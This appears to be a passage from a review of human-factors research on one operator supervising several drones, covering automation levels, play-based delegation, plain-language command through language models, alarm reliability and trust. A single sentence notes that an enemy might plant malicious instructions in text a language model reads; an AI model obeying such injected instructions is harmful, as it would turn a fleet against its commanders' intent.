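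Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea in 2014 by combining 18 experiments from several fields, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation within a stage, automated a later stage, or both. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the versions in each experiment by outcome and counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if the outcome tended to rise with automation and negative if it tended to fall.

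| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The first two rows support the trade-off, and both correlations were statistically significant. The evidence on workload was more mixed. Six experiments found that it fell as automation increased, two found that it rose, and four found no relationship. All these figures measure how consistently the results pointed in one direction, not how large the effects were, so a designer can't use them to predict how many more seconds or mistakes to expect after a failure. All but four experiments used students as participants.

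The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing an action. There, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers argued that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation and better prepared to take over, so people should keep some part in deciding and acting if recovery from failure is a serious concern. But the coefficients for the individual experiments suggest that the −0.90 comes from only two of the six, both by members of the same research team. This result is a reasonable basis for caution, but not for a firm rule about where to stop automating.

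Some researchers recommend a medium level of automation as a compromise. Chen and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Manzey and others in which people who had used the highest level of automation to diagnose faults did worse when they had to return to manual work. Manzey and others recommended medium levels if operators need to maintain their manual skills. The later meta-analysis found no level below which adding automation avoided this problem, so a medium level reduces it but doesn't eliminate it.

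The evidence for supervising several drones is weaker still. The 18 experiments included the Air Force routing experiment and Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with four drones. In the routing experiment, more automation made routine performance worse, the only such result among the 16 experiments that measured it. In the four-drone experiment, the degree of automation had no consistent relationship with routine performance or situation awareness. Neither experiment tested how well people took over after the automation failed completely, so the expected harm from such a failure for a drone operator is a plausible inference from other jobs.

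### A test in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. The operators used a computer aid to carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, working without automation and with three degrees of it. More automation did not make them significantly worse at handling failures, and by the researchers' measure it improved their situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

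Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the model properly. Their main objection was that a valve in the simulated plant failed to close while the computer aid kept working, whereas the model predicts trouble when the aid itself stops or gives wrong advice. Similarly, good planning software could well help a drone operator handle an engine failure but leave the operator unprepared for a failure of the software itself.

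Wickens and colleagues raised four other objections. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. It tested situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings currently were, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. Their last objection was that the operators' own ratings deserved more weight. Those ratings showed more of the problems associated with being out of touch with the process as automation increased.

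The objection about the valve is convincing and limits what the experiment can show. The experiment is still useful evidence that trained crews can handle plant faults with a highly automated aid, as long as the aid keeps working. Wickens and colleagues, three of whom worked on the 2014 analysis, accept Jamieson and Skraaning's point that studies with real operators in complex settings are lacking. They say it is an open question whether the model applies to such work.

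### Are levels useful for design?

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already recommended in 2012 that the department stop using levels of autonomy. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, it argued that levels draw attention to the computer when the important thing is how the person and the computer work together, and that they suggest a vehicle can work at one level for a whole mission. The board wanted designers to specify which mental tasks belong to the person and which to the computer, to let that division change between phases of a mission and between ranks of command, and to make the resulting trade-offs visible.

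The four stages address part of this criticism, because they let designers assign different levels of automation to finding a target and firing at it. They don't cover how the person and the software should exchange information, or how the division of work should change during the mission. In the four-drone simulator, for instance, "level 6" means that the operator can veto a strike, but it doesn't indicate that the order to cancel it will arrive in a chat window among other messages.

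In a related argument among human factors researchers, David Kaber questioned how useful levels of automation were for design and pointed out that individual experiments gave inconsistent results. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the framework and argued that simpler or more detailed versions of the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, were more doubtful. They argued that complex systems behave in ways that simple ones don't, so simple experiments can't reliably predict how people will perform in them. They preferred to study complex work directly and draw design principles from that.

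The experiments with several drones offer some support to both sides. Consent produced the best results in 2002 and made no difference in 2004, while its nearest equivalent produced the worst results in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. A level of automation clearly doesn't predict performance well by itself, but it does specify precisely what the software will do if the operator doesn't respond, which anyone buying or commanding an armed drone needs to know.

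### What researchers use now

Levels remain in use, but much of the recent work is about when a system should change levels rather than which fixed level is best. In 2025, researchers proposing adaptive automation for industry still cited the 2014 trade-off as a reason to shift tasks between people and machines as conditions change. Giolando and Adams's 2025 workload forecasts, described earlier, could help such a system act before the operator is overloaded. The next section covers another approach, in which the operator adjusts how much to delegate.

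In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of the ways automation can fail. It could help settle arguments like the one about the valve, although some of its definitions overlap and it does not link causes to effects.

Research on cars still relies heavily on levels of automation. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined studies of partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching. They describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

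## Can an operator command by plays and plain language?

A designer who fixes the level of automation in advance has to guess how much help the operator will want. With delegation, the operator makes that choice. The operator might set each drone's route by hand when little is happening, but could name a task and let software work out the rest when three problems arise at once.

In 2007 Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman described how an operator could command machines by calling plays, in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*. They took the idea from team sports. A coach calls a play by name, and the players, who have all learned it, decide how to carry it out against their opponents. A play for drones is likewise a named template for a group task, which the operator can adjust before the drones carry it out.

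Delegation requires the operator and the software to share a hierarchical model of the tasks. A play for searching a valley, for example, might include flying there, dividing up the area, photographing each part and returning. Because they share this breakdown, the operator can order the whole search or specify only the altitude of one drone on the way in.

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, adds that the operator remains responsible for the outcome and has to know the software's limits in order to give more detailed instructions when its abilities are in doubt. Each order also defines how much the software may decide alone. The operator can require it to check back before it uses a particular drone, but each check uses some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

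Miller lists five ways to delegate, which an operator can combine. The examples in the middle column are illustrations.

| What the operator gives | Example | What the software must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Get pictures of the bridge by noon | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Search the north bank, then the south | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
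| Things to avoid | Stay out of the valley | Avoid them if possible, or report that it can't |
| Things to include | Approach from the east with two drones | Include them if possible, or report that it can't |
| Priorities | Saving fuel matters more than speed | Choose the option that does best by those priorities |

Software given a goal can behave differently from software given a plan. If the bridge turns out to be visible only from the south bank, software with the goal can go straight there, while software with the plan still searches the north bank first.

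### One play from call to execution

Miller describes a prototype, developed with Honeywell Laboratories, for planning missions by teams of combat drones. The operator starts by picking one of three plays, "airfield denial", an attack meant to stop an enemy from using an airfield. In the software's template for this mission, the drones fly in, attack and fly out, and may also have to attack air defences before or during the main strike.

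The template doesn't include the airfield's location, so the operator marks the target on a map, along with a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then press a button marked "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planning software, or open parts of the play and fill in more details.

| Part of the mission | Who decides |
|---|---|
| The play, the target and the other three points | The operator |
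| Which drones to use, whether they fly in formation or dispersed, altitude limits, waypoints | The operator, or the planner if the operator leaves them open |
| The remaining steps, and whether the whole plan is feasible | The planner |
| Momentary adjustments during the flight | Separate event-handling software |

The operator could create a workable plan for several drones with as few as five selections. If the operator chose targets beyond the drones' fuel range, the planner reported that it couldn't find a plan that met the instructions.

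Suppose four drones are on their way to the airfield when one develops an engine fault and turns back. In Miller's design for live missions, the planner keeps checking whether the mission can still succeed, and alerts the operator if an equipment failure, a headwind or enemy action has made that impossible. The operator could then add a spare drone, drop part of the attack or call it off. The software may send the spare without approval only if the operator gave it that authority at the start. The operator therefore still has to choose between consent and exception, but can choose separately for each play.

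This part was still a design. The prototype planned missions before take-off, and it had no way for operators to define new top-level plays.

### RoboFlag: plays against a live opponent

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, including Miller, tested a simple version of Miller's playbook in three experiments. Participants played RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag, with up to eight robots against an opposing team of the same size. Depending on the interface, they could call plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

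In the first experiment, the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive. With the delegation interface, participants won more often and finished sooner.

In the second experiment, participants did best when they could switch freely between plays and waypoints, although their workload rose slightly. Plays alone may not be enough. For example, a play that sends robots around one side of the field could fail if a defender blocks the way, but a participant with waypoints can steer one robot past the defender and leave the rest to the play. The rise in workload is unsurprising, since a person with two ways of giving orders also has to choose between them.

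The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how general an order could be and in whether a participant could give a play to one robot or to several. The flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but this advantage disappeared with eight, when an operator would most need the help. Participants may have been too busy with eight robots to use the finer controls. But they also faced eight opponents instead of four, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more robots from that of more opponents.

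The researchers also simulated the participants' work on a computer, and the simulated workload varied across interfaces much as the measured workload had. In this kind of model, one of the main influences on workload is how often a person has to intervene manually for the mission to succeed. A designer who wants to know how many vehicles an operator can supervise through plays therefore needs to estimate how often the plays will fail.

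### IMPACT: twelve vehicles and 25 plays

The US Air Force Research Laboratory led the development of IMPACT, a prototype control station for one operator defending a military base with drones, ground vehicles and boats. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, report that it let the operator effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles.

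*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes how the interface handles a simple play. The operator calls for air surveillance of a building. One program recommends a drone based on travel time, fuel and other factors, and a second calculates a route that avoids no-fly zones. A third monitors the play and alerts the operator if the drone will be late. The operator can also add details the software may not have, such as poor visibility, or build a play from scratch.

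The laboratory compared IMPACT with a baseline station that represented the state of the art but had no plays. The eight participants were all serving or former military personnel, and most had flown drones. They trained for a full day and then did four one-hour missions, one simpler and one more complex with each station. The operator had 12 vehicles and, with IMPACT, 25 plays. Messages arrived about events such as an unidentified boat, and the operator had to send vehicles to investigate or defend the base while keeping up routine inspections.

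Operators did better with IMPACT on several measures of mission performance, preferred it, and needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to carry out a play. They called 388 plays, about one every two and a half minutes per operator. That pace is demanding to keep up for an hour, which makes the result more impressive than if the vehicles had mostly patrolled undisturbed.

The operator had help with the 12 vehicles, which limits what the result shows. Software did the driving and flying, and a member of the research team at a separate station acted as the sensor operator and passed on what the cameras showed, so the operator didn't have to interpret the video. In the experiments described earlier, studying video was one of the main reasons the number of vehicles fell to two or three. The laboratory also compared IMPACT with the baseline only at 12 vehicles, so the test didn't establish the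 maximum number one person can control.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the plays, because the comparison tested them together with IMPACT's planning software, new displays, task list and spoken questions. A test that gave both stations the same planner and displays, but plays to only one, would have isolated the effect of the plays.

*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) came closer to this. Six pairs of young men shared up to five simulated drones, and the two men in each pair covered neighbouring areas. They played video games for about 14 hours a week on average but had no military, flying or drone experience. Their tasks, from most to least important, were dealing with high-value targets, tracking military vehicles, marking civilian vehicles and answering chat messages. The researchers compared plays with manual control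 and with a set of camera tools, such as one that linked two drones so that their cameras pointed at the same spot.

Plays gave better accuracy than either alternative and the highest combined score. That score gave more weight to the more important tasks, so different priorities could have changed the size of the advantage. With only six pairs, this is modest evidence, but it agrees with the IMPACT comparison, which used a different simulator and different people. Porat was one of the researchers, and the linked drones resemble those in her earlier experiments.

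### What happened when operators could speak

IMPACT operators could call plays by mouse, touchscreen or voice. In a first, smaller experiment with six vehicles and 13 plays, only two of the six operators whose data the researchers analysed used voice. In the comparison with the baseline, operators called three of the 388 plays by voice and none by touch.

The speech recognition was poor, getting about 23 percent of words wrong even when operators used phrases it was designed to handle, and 34 percent across everything they said. If errors at the lower rate were random, only about a quarter of five-word commands would come through intact. The share could be higher because real errors tend to cluster in particular phrases and voices, but several operators complained of having to repeat themselves.

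Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, so IMPACT's error rates are a poor guide to a current system's. But some of the operators' other reasons for choosing the mouse still apply. They had a map in front of them and a hand on the mouse, and seven of the eight used a menu that appeared when they clicked on a place or vehicle. In the first experiment, plays that operators completed correctly took only about 2.5 seconds longer by voice than by mouse, so even a fast, accurate voice system might save little time for someone already looking at the right spot on the map.

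In other tests, too, the benefit of speech depended on what it replaced. In an earlier flight demonstration with several drones, operators reacted to events significantly faster when they called plays by voice, because they could skip a cumbersome menu. When Levulis and colleagues had people monitor three simulated drones and two crewed helicopters, touch alone and touch combined with speech both worked better than speech alone.

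The three spoken orders in the IMPACT comparison also showed that a confirmation step can cause long delays. After speaking, the operator had to confirm the play before the vehicles would act, but the two operators who used speech went on to call other plays first. The spoken plays took 14 minutes on average to complete. The operators may have assumed that the order had gone through, or they may have forgotten it. Fan-out models treat this kind of delay as time vehicles spend waiting because the operator has not noticed that they need attention.

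Operators did use speech to ask questions. For instance, when the commander asked how soon a vehicle could reach a gate, they usually asked the software aloud, despite its speech recognition errors. Such a question has no convenient icon to click, and if the software mishears it, no vehicle is sent to the wrong place.

### From recognised phrases to language models

Older voice interfaces generally matched speech to a fixed set of commands. IMPACT's first version recognised 84 words, and its second could recognise tens of millions of phrases built from 322 words. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface developed for DARPA's OFFSET swarm programme, in which operators sketched symbols on a map to order group tactics. A headset version included voice commands.

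Strachan's *Team Players*, a 2026 article in the maritime trade press, describes several projects that aim for freer language. The US Army's JUDI used statistical classifiers to work out what a soldier wanted from a robot. Word2Wave and OceanChat, both from American universities, use language models to turn spoken or written instructions into mission plans for underwater vehicles. Anura, from the company Primordial Labs, lets people assign tasks to uncrewed systems by voice.

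Before an operator can command a fleet in plain language, software has to turn the operator's words into a structured order that names a task, a place, a time and any limits. A planner can then choose vehicles and routes, much as it would after a click on a menu. A language model can work with plays instead of replacing them, by matching the operator's sentence to a known play, which gives the operator something definite to check.

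Strachan quotes an example from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. An operator tells the system to shadow a vessel at 20 kilometres and avoid radar exposure. In Miller's terms, this order combines a task, a distance to keep and something to avoid. A human crew would probably understand it, but the software still has to work out which vessel the operator means, whose radars to avoid and when to stop.

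The hardest question is what to do if the vehicle can't stay at 20 kilometres without entering radar coverage, because the order doesn't rank the two instructions. Miller's fifth way to delegate resolves such conflicts by assigning values to outcomes in advance. His team had used this approach to share out communications capacity on a battlefield. Suppose the commander gives keeping contact with the vessel a value of 5 and radar exposure a value of −8. Staying close scores 5 − 8 = −3, while dropping back and losing contact scores 0, so the software makes the vehicle drop back. If the commander gives the same order but sets radar exposure at −3, staying close scores 2 and the software keeps the vehicle close despite the exposure.

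Strachan warns that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, and that small differences in phrasing can change the meaning of an order. An enemy might also try to insert malicious instructions into the text the model reads. More capable models should misread fewer orders and may be better at asking for clarification when they need it. But they can't recover a priority the commander never stated, and each question takes some of the operator's time.

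The article gives no results from operators using these systems to supervise several vehicles. Producing a valid mission plan from a written or spoken order is a useful technical result, but it doesn't show that an operator can manage more vehicles. A controlled test would keep the vehicles and the planner the same, change only how people give orders, and measure both the time spent and the number of misunderstood orders.

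### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon is now trying to buy this kind of interface for whole fleets. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes a competition worth up to $100 million, launched on 13 January with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the US Navy. The software must turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into orders that different makes of vehicle can carry out, and must help people understand what the vehicles are doing.

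Companies had until 25 January to enter. The competition then runs as a series of sprints, each harder than the last, and a company that fails one can't continue to the next. The government expects to make several awards, and companies that succeed can move directly to further contracts.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, wants people to give orders in plain language, stating effects, limits, timing and priorities, without clicking through menus. In the IMPACT experiment, operators who had a good menu and a choice of methods almost always clicked. The contest's software will have much better speech recognition than IMPACT had, and an order to a whole fleet may be harder to express with clicks than a play for one boat. But it is still an assumption that operators will prefer plain language, and the contest could test it.

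On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon said the programme had advanced. Newsroom America reports that a Navy official working on the programme said the companies were building capabilities that reduce operator workload. The announcement doesn't include how workload was measured, how many vehicles each operator supervised or how often the software misunderstood an order. The January launch notice has no operator data either. The Pentagon says it will publish the results when the challenge is complete.

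The sprints can show which companies' software works with real vehicles, and failing companies drop out quickly. But the results may not show whether the software lets one person supervise more vehicles. To test that, the organisers would also need to compare it with another interface and record who else helped. The government wants companies to work alongside operators during the contest, which should improve the software but could also mean that its developers are present when something goes wrong.

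### Checking that the machine understood

A short order saves time only if the operator can check the result quickly. Suppose calling a play from a menu takes 15 seconds, while speaking the same order takes 5 seconds and checking the software's interpretation takes another 5. Speech then saves 5 seconds per order. If correcting a misunderstood order takes 30 seconds, an error in one order out of six cancels the saving. This assumes that menu orders need no correction and that the operator catches every mistake.

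The check matters most when a wrong interpretation looks reasonable. An operator will probably notice a drone heading for the wrong county, but may miss one that heads for the right bridge and circles the wrong bank unless they compare the plan with what they meant. IMPACT helped by drawing proposed routes as dashed lines and routes in use as solid ones, which let operators inspect a play on the map before confirming it. Repeating an order back to the operator is a weaker check because it shows only that the software recognized the words.

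The Air Force experiments on route planning showed that checking automation's output can take more time than the automation saves. Plays reduce this problem if operators know in advance what each one does. A language model that can produce a different plan for every phrasing is more flexible but less predictable.

### Situations that no play fits

A set of plays covers the events its designers expected. According to *The impact of human-automation collaboration in decentralized multiple unmanned vehicle control*, planning software in general is faster than people at choosing routes and allocating vehicles, but it can be brittle when something unexpected happens, and an operator can contribute experience and reasoning that the software lacks.

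Adding more plays helps up to a point. Pilots who tried an earlier play system worried about having to remember many plays and their details, and a longer list also takes longer to search. IMPACT's menus dealt with this partly by showing only the plays that suited the chosen place or vehicle. Plain language could make it easier to describe an unusual task, but that only helps if the underlying planner can carry out the task, however fluently the language model replies.

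The remaining option is manual control, which proved useful in RoboFlag. But an operator who takes over one of 12 boats has less attention for the other 11. An operator using plays therefore needs few enough vehicles to manage when the plays don't work, even if that is rare.

### Losing sight of single vehicles

An operator who orders a search by six drones may not know where each one is. Delegation is partly meant to spare the operator from keeping track. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that automation generally can't save people work if they have to know everything it is doing and why. He proposes that the act of delegating should determine what the software reports. If an operator asks for pictures of a bridge by noon, the software should report a delay that threatens the deadline, but it need not report every turn.

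This seems a better target than Donovan's demand that the human always clearly understand what the system is doing and why, at least if "what" includes every vehicle's movements. But software that reports only on the current order may omit information the operator will need next. The drone could deliver its pictures by noon but have too little fuel for the following task, and the software might not report this because the order didn't mention fuel.

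The designers of IMPACT had a milder version of the problem. In a later study, 24 people each worked with a human or software teammate and used an on-screen task list. They rated the list well, but wanted to see how far each task had progressed without opening it, and which plays belonged to it. Frost and colleagues redesigned the list to give each task a bar divided into steps, with finished steps shaded, and to match the task's colour to its plays on the map. They had not yet tested whether operators performed better with the new version. The bar shows how many steps remain, but the operator still has to look at the map or open the task to find out which vehicle is delaying it.

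## What happens when the automation is sometimes wrong?

An operator who no longer follows every vehicle depends on software to report when one has a problem. The software can fail to report a real problem (a miss) or report one that doesn't exist (a false alarm). Designers can usually reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. For example, an alarm that sounds when an engine reaches 100 degrees will miss fewer failures than one set at 110 degrees, but it will also sound more often when the engine is healthy.

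In 2001 the researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm. Reliance means assuming that all is well while the alarm is silent and attending to something else. Compliance means dropping other work to respond when it sounds. Misses should weaken reliance, because the operator learns that a fault can occur without an alarm and goes back to checking the gauges. False alarms should weaken compliance, because the operator learns that an alarm may sound when nothing is wrong.

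### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose software makes 1,000 checks on a fleet of drones, and ten of them involve a real fault. The software catches 90 percent of the faults and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 990 checks.

| | Real fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Silence | 1 | 891 | 892 |

The software is right in 900 of the 1,000 checks, but only 9 of its 108 alarms, or about 8 percent, are real. Faults are so rare that false alarms from a tenth of the healthy cases far outnumber real alarms from nine tenths of the faults. The software is much more reliable when it gives no alarm, because only one of those 892 cases contains a fault.

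An operator who learns to ignore these alarms is reacting sensibly to experience, but will miss the nine real faults among them. The software may still be worth having because it reduces the number of cases to check. If each check takes 10 seconds, investigating every alarm takes 18 minutes, while checking all 1,000 cases by hand would take nearly three hours. A stricter setting might catch 70 percent of the faults and flag 2 percent of the healthy cases. It would raise about 27 alarms, seven of them real, but miss three faults instead of one. The better setting depends on how serious a missed fault would be and how much other work the operator has.

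### One drone with an unreliable alarm

Dixon and Wickens (2006) tested Meyer's distinction in two experiments with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. The participants flew a simulated drone between waypoints, searched for targets and watched four gauges, with an alarm to help them notice faults. When the alarm was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer responses to faults, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks.

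Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, repeated part of this work with an eye tracker, although their paper came out first. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups: one with no alarm, one with a perfect alarm, and two with alarms that the researchers rated as 60 percent reliable because each made four errors in a session with ten faults. One imperfect alarm gave three false alarms and missed one fault, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three faults. The researchers told the pilots which kind of error to expect. "Busy" below means that a fault occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target.

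| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults noticed when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Response time when not busy | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Time spent looking at the gauges when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Camouflaged targets found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

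When pilots were busy, those whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, compared with about 4 seconds for pilots with the other two alarms. They then seem to have spent another 7.5 seconds checking that the fault was real. Three false alarms in a session were enough to make pilots this cautious, even though at least twice as many alarms were real.

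Pilots whose alarm mostly missed faults watched the gauges more than pilots with no alarm. The extra watching did not help them notice faults. They also found fewer targets, but the differences in target search were not statistically significant. The alarm's errors did not affect either group's main job of flying to the targets and reporting on them. With about ten pilots in each group and ten faults per pilot, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the eye movements fit Meyer's account well.

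### Are false alarms worse than misses?

One result in the table does not fit the pattern. Pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms but almost never missed a fault looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with a perfect alarm. The false alarms had apparently weakened pilots' reliance on the alarm as well as their compliance with it.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with many more errors. Each of 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. Half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each, contained a fault. One unreliable alarm sounded for all 40 faults but also in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults. Both were therefore right in 60 percent of trials.

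Students whose alarm missed some faults caught 95 percent of the missed faults themselves. When the alarm did sound, they responded as quickly as students with a perfect alarm. Students whose alarm sounded falsely took about 1.7 seconds to respond to a real alarm instead of 0.4, and were worse at telling faults from normal readings than students with no alarm. They also steered worse than students with a perfect alarm, even in the first seconds of a trial, before any alarm had sounded. In this experiment, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

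People notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms may do more to lower their trust in the whole system. The repeated sounds may also have been distracting in themselves. Dixon and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

This result does not always hold. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that misses hurt performance and that an alert with four false alarms for every miss improved it. It also matters what counts as a false alarm. Chen and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Lees and Lee in which alarms that had a legitimate cause but required no response increased trust and compliance. A drone operator might accept a low-fuel warning for a drone already flying home, because the reason for the warning is obvious.

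### Is 70 percent reliability the minimum?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids, from which they drew 35 comparisons of performance with and without an aid. They fitted a line relating an aid's benefit to its reliability. The line crossed zero at about 70 percent, so people with less reliable aids generally did worse than people with none. Reliability mattered more when workload was high. Wickens and Dixon took this to mean that busy people depend on an aid, even a poor one, to protect their other tasks.

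The drone experiment shows how much the crossover can shift with workload. The reliability of the two unreliable alarms stayed the same all session, but whether a 60 percent reliable alarm was better than none depended on how busy the pilots were. When pilots were not busy, both alarms cut their response times by more than half, and every pilot noticed every fault. When pilots were busy, they noticed far fewer faults with either alarm than without one.

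The percentage also depends on how common faults are. The software in the 1,000 checks is 90 percent reliable, well above the supposed minimum, yet 92 percent of its alarms are false. Software that never raised an alarm would be 99 percent reliable but would miss every fault. In the joystick experiment, where half the trials had a fault, 40 of the 72 alarms from the worst system were real. That system was only 60 percent reliable overall, but each of its alarms deserved much more attention than one from the 90 percent reliable software.

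The 70 percent figure is a useful warning that a poor aid can do harm, but it is a weak basis for a purchasing standard. A buyer would learn more from the proportion of faults caught, the proportion of healthy cases flagged, the expected number of faults and the time it takes to check an alarm. (The figure is unrelated to the 70 percent rule for utilization.)

### More vehicles produce more errors

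If every drone has its own monitoring software, the number of false alarms grows with the fleet. Suppose the software from the example checks each drone once a minute and the operator takes 20 seconds to investigate an alarm. One drone produces six or seven alarms an hour, which take up 4 percent of the operator's time. Ten drones produce about 65 alarms and take up 36 percent. Twenty drones take up 72 percent, leaving little more than a quarter of the operator's time for planning routes, looking at targets and everything else.

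Misses, where the automation fails to signal a problem, also become harder to catch as the fleet grows. An operator with one drone can check its gauges between other tasks, but an operator with 20 can check each drone only a twentieth as often. Operators of larger fleets therefore have to rely more on the automation's alerts, which makes a missed problem more dangerous.

According to Bray-Miners and colleagues, Levinthal and Wickens (2006) had 42 people supervise two simulated drones in one session and four in another while also looking for tanks. Some had no help finding the tanks. The others had software that was either 90 percent reliable or 60 percent reliable, with three false alarms for every miss or three misses for every false alarm.

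With four drones, people spotted tanks less accurately and more slowly, and the drones sat idle for longer. The software's reliability made no significant difference to accuracy, but people responded more slowly when the software was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses. Chen and colleagues report that Levinthal and Wickens considered the software prone to false alarms more disruptive overall.

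The interaction between the software and the number of drones is harder to interpret. Going from two drones to four slowed people most when they had no software, so even a poor aid seemed to reduce the slowdown. But accuracy fell most among people with the 90 percent reliable software and least among those with none, perhaps because people relied more on good software when they were busy. These differences were trends, not firm statistical results. The experiment also stopped at four drones, so the calculation for 20 is an extrapolation.

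Trust can change with the number of vehicles too. In the 2002 experiment by Ruff and others described earlier, trust in management by consent rose with the number of drones when the software was perfect. When the software was 95 percent reliable, trust fell as the number of drones rose, under both management by consent and management by exception. One plausible reason is that people with four drones see more decisions in the same time, and therefore more mistakes at the same error rate.

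### Different people need different alarms

Attentional control is a person's ability to focus attention and shift it when necessary, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Chen and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Chen and Terrence in which the more harmful kind of error depended on people's attentional control. False alarms were worse for people who rated their attentional control as high, because they stopped using the aid, while misses were worse for those who rated it as low, because they depended on the aid too much.

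In Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011), *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, participants managed four simulated ground robots with the help of RoboLeader, software that suggested changes to the robots' plans. Participants' attentional control affected how well they handled the whole job, especially the secondary tasks of communicating and watching gauges. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* describes the same kind of task, with RoboLeader 60 or 90 percent reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. The type of error affected target detection, route editing and situation awareness, all of which required a lot of looking around the screen.

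An average result can therefore hide two groups with opposite problems. Reducing false alarms might help one operator but expose another, who rarely checks anything, to more misses. Letting operators adjust the threshold may not solve this, because people who depend too much on an aid may not know that they do.

### Trusting an aid too little or too much

An operator should overrule software only when the operator is more likely to be right, but people are bad at judging how likely they or the software are to be right. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Dzindolet and others in which people used target-detection software differently depending on when they saw its answer. People who decided before seeing the answer tended to stick with their decision, even when the software was better. People who saw the answer together with the picture tended to accept it too readily. Considering the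 software's answer meant extra work in the first case and saved work in the second.

In a 2007 study by Beck and others, 84 percent of participants who knew that a target detection aid outperformed them still tended not to use it. Combining performance feedback with scenario training reduced this tendency.

Overtrust is more dangerous in supervision because it goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. In the Air Force routing experiments described earlier, people missed an error after the software had been right several times in a row. In the 2008 study by Manzey and others, about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from software that was usually right. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two forms of overtrust at the automation's first failure. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice,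 and complacency leaves them unprepared when the advice doesn't come.

Requiring human approval does not remove either risk. Olson and Sarter found in a 2001 simulation that airline pilots under time pressure often failed to detect conflicts before approving the automation's proposals, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

### Does showing the machine's reasoning help?

Operators might be better at recognising when software is wrong if they could see the reasons for its recommendations. Mercado and colleagues tested this in 2016 with simulated air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, software recommended a best plan and a backup. In three of every eight missions, the software's first choice was wrong because it lacked information such as new intelligence or the commander's intentions. Participants used three versions of the display. The simplest showed the plans,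 the second added the reasons for them, and the third also added the expected outcome and its uncertainty.

As the display showed more information, participants made better choices and their trust increased, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. This is a good result because operators need to know when to reject a recommendation. But participants dealt with one mission at a time and knew that outside information could make a plan wrong. An operator with five alarms waiting might not read the reasons for any of them.

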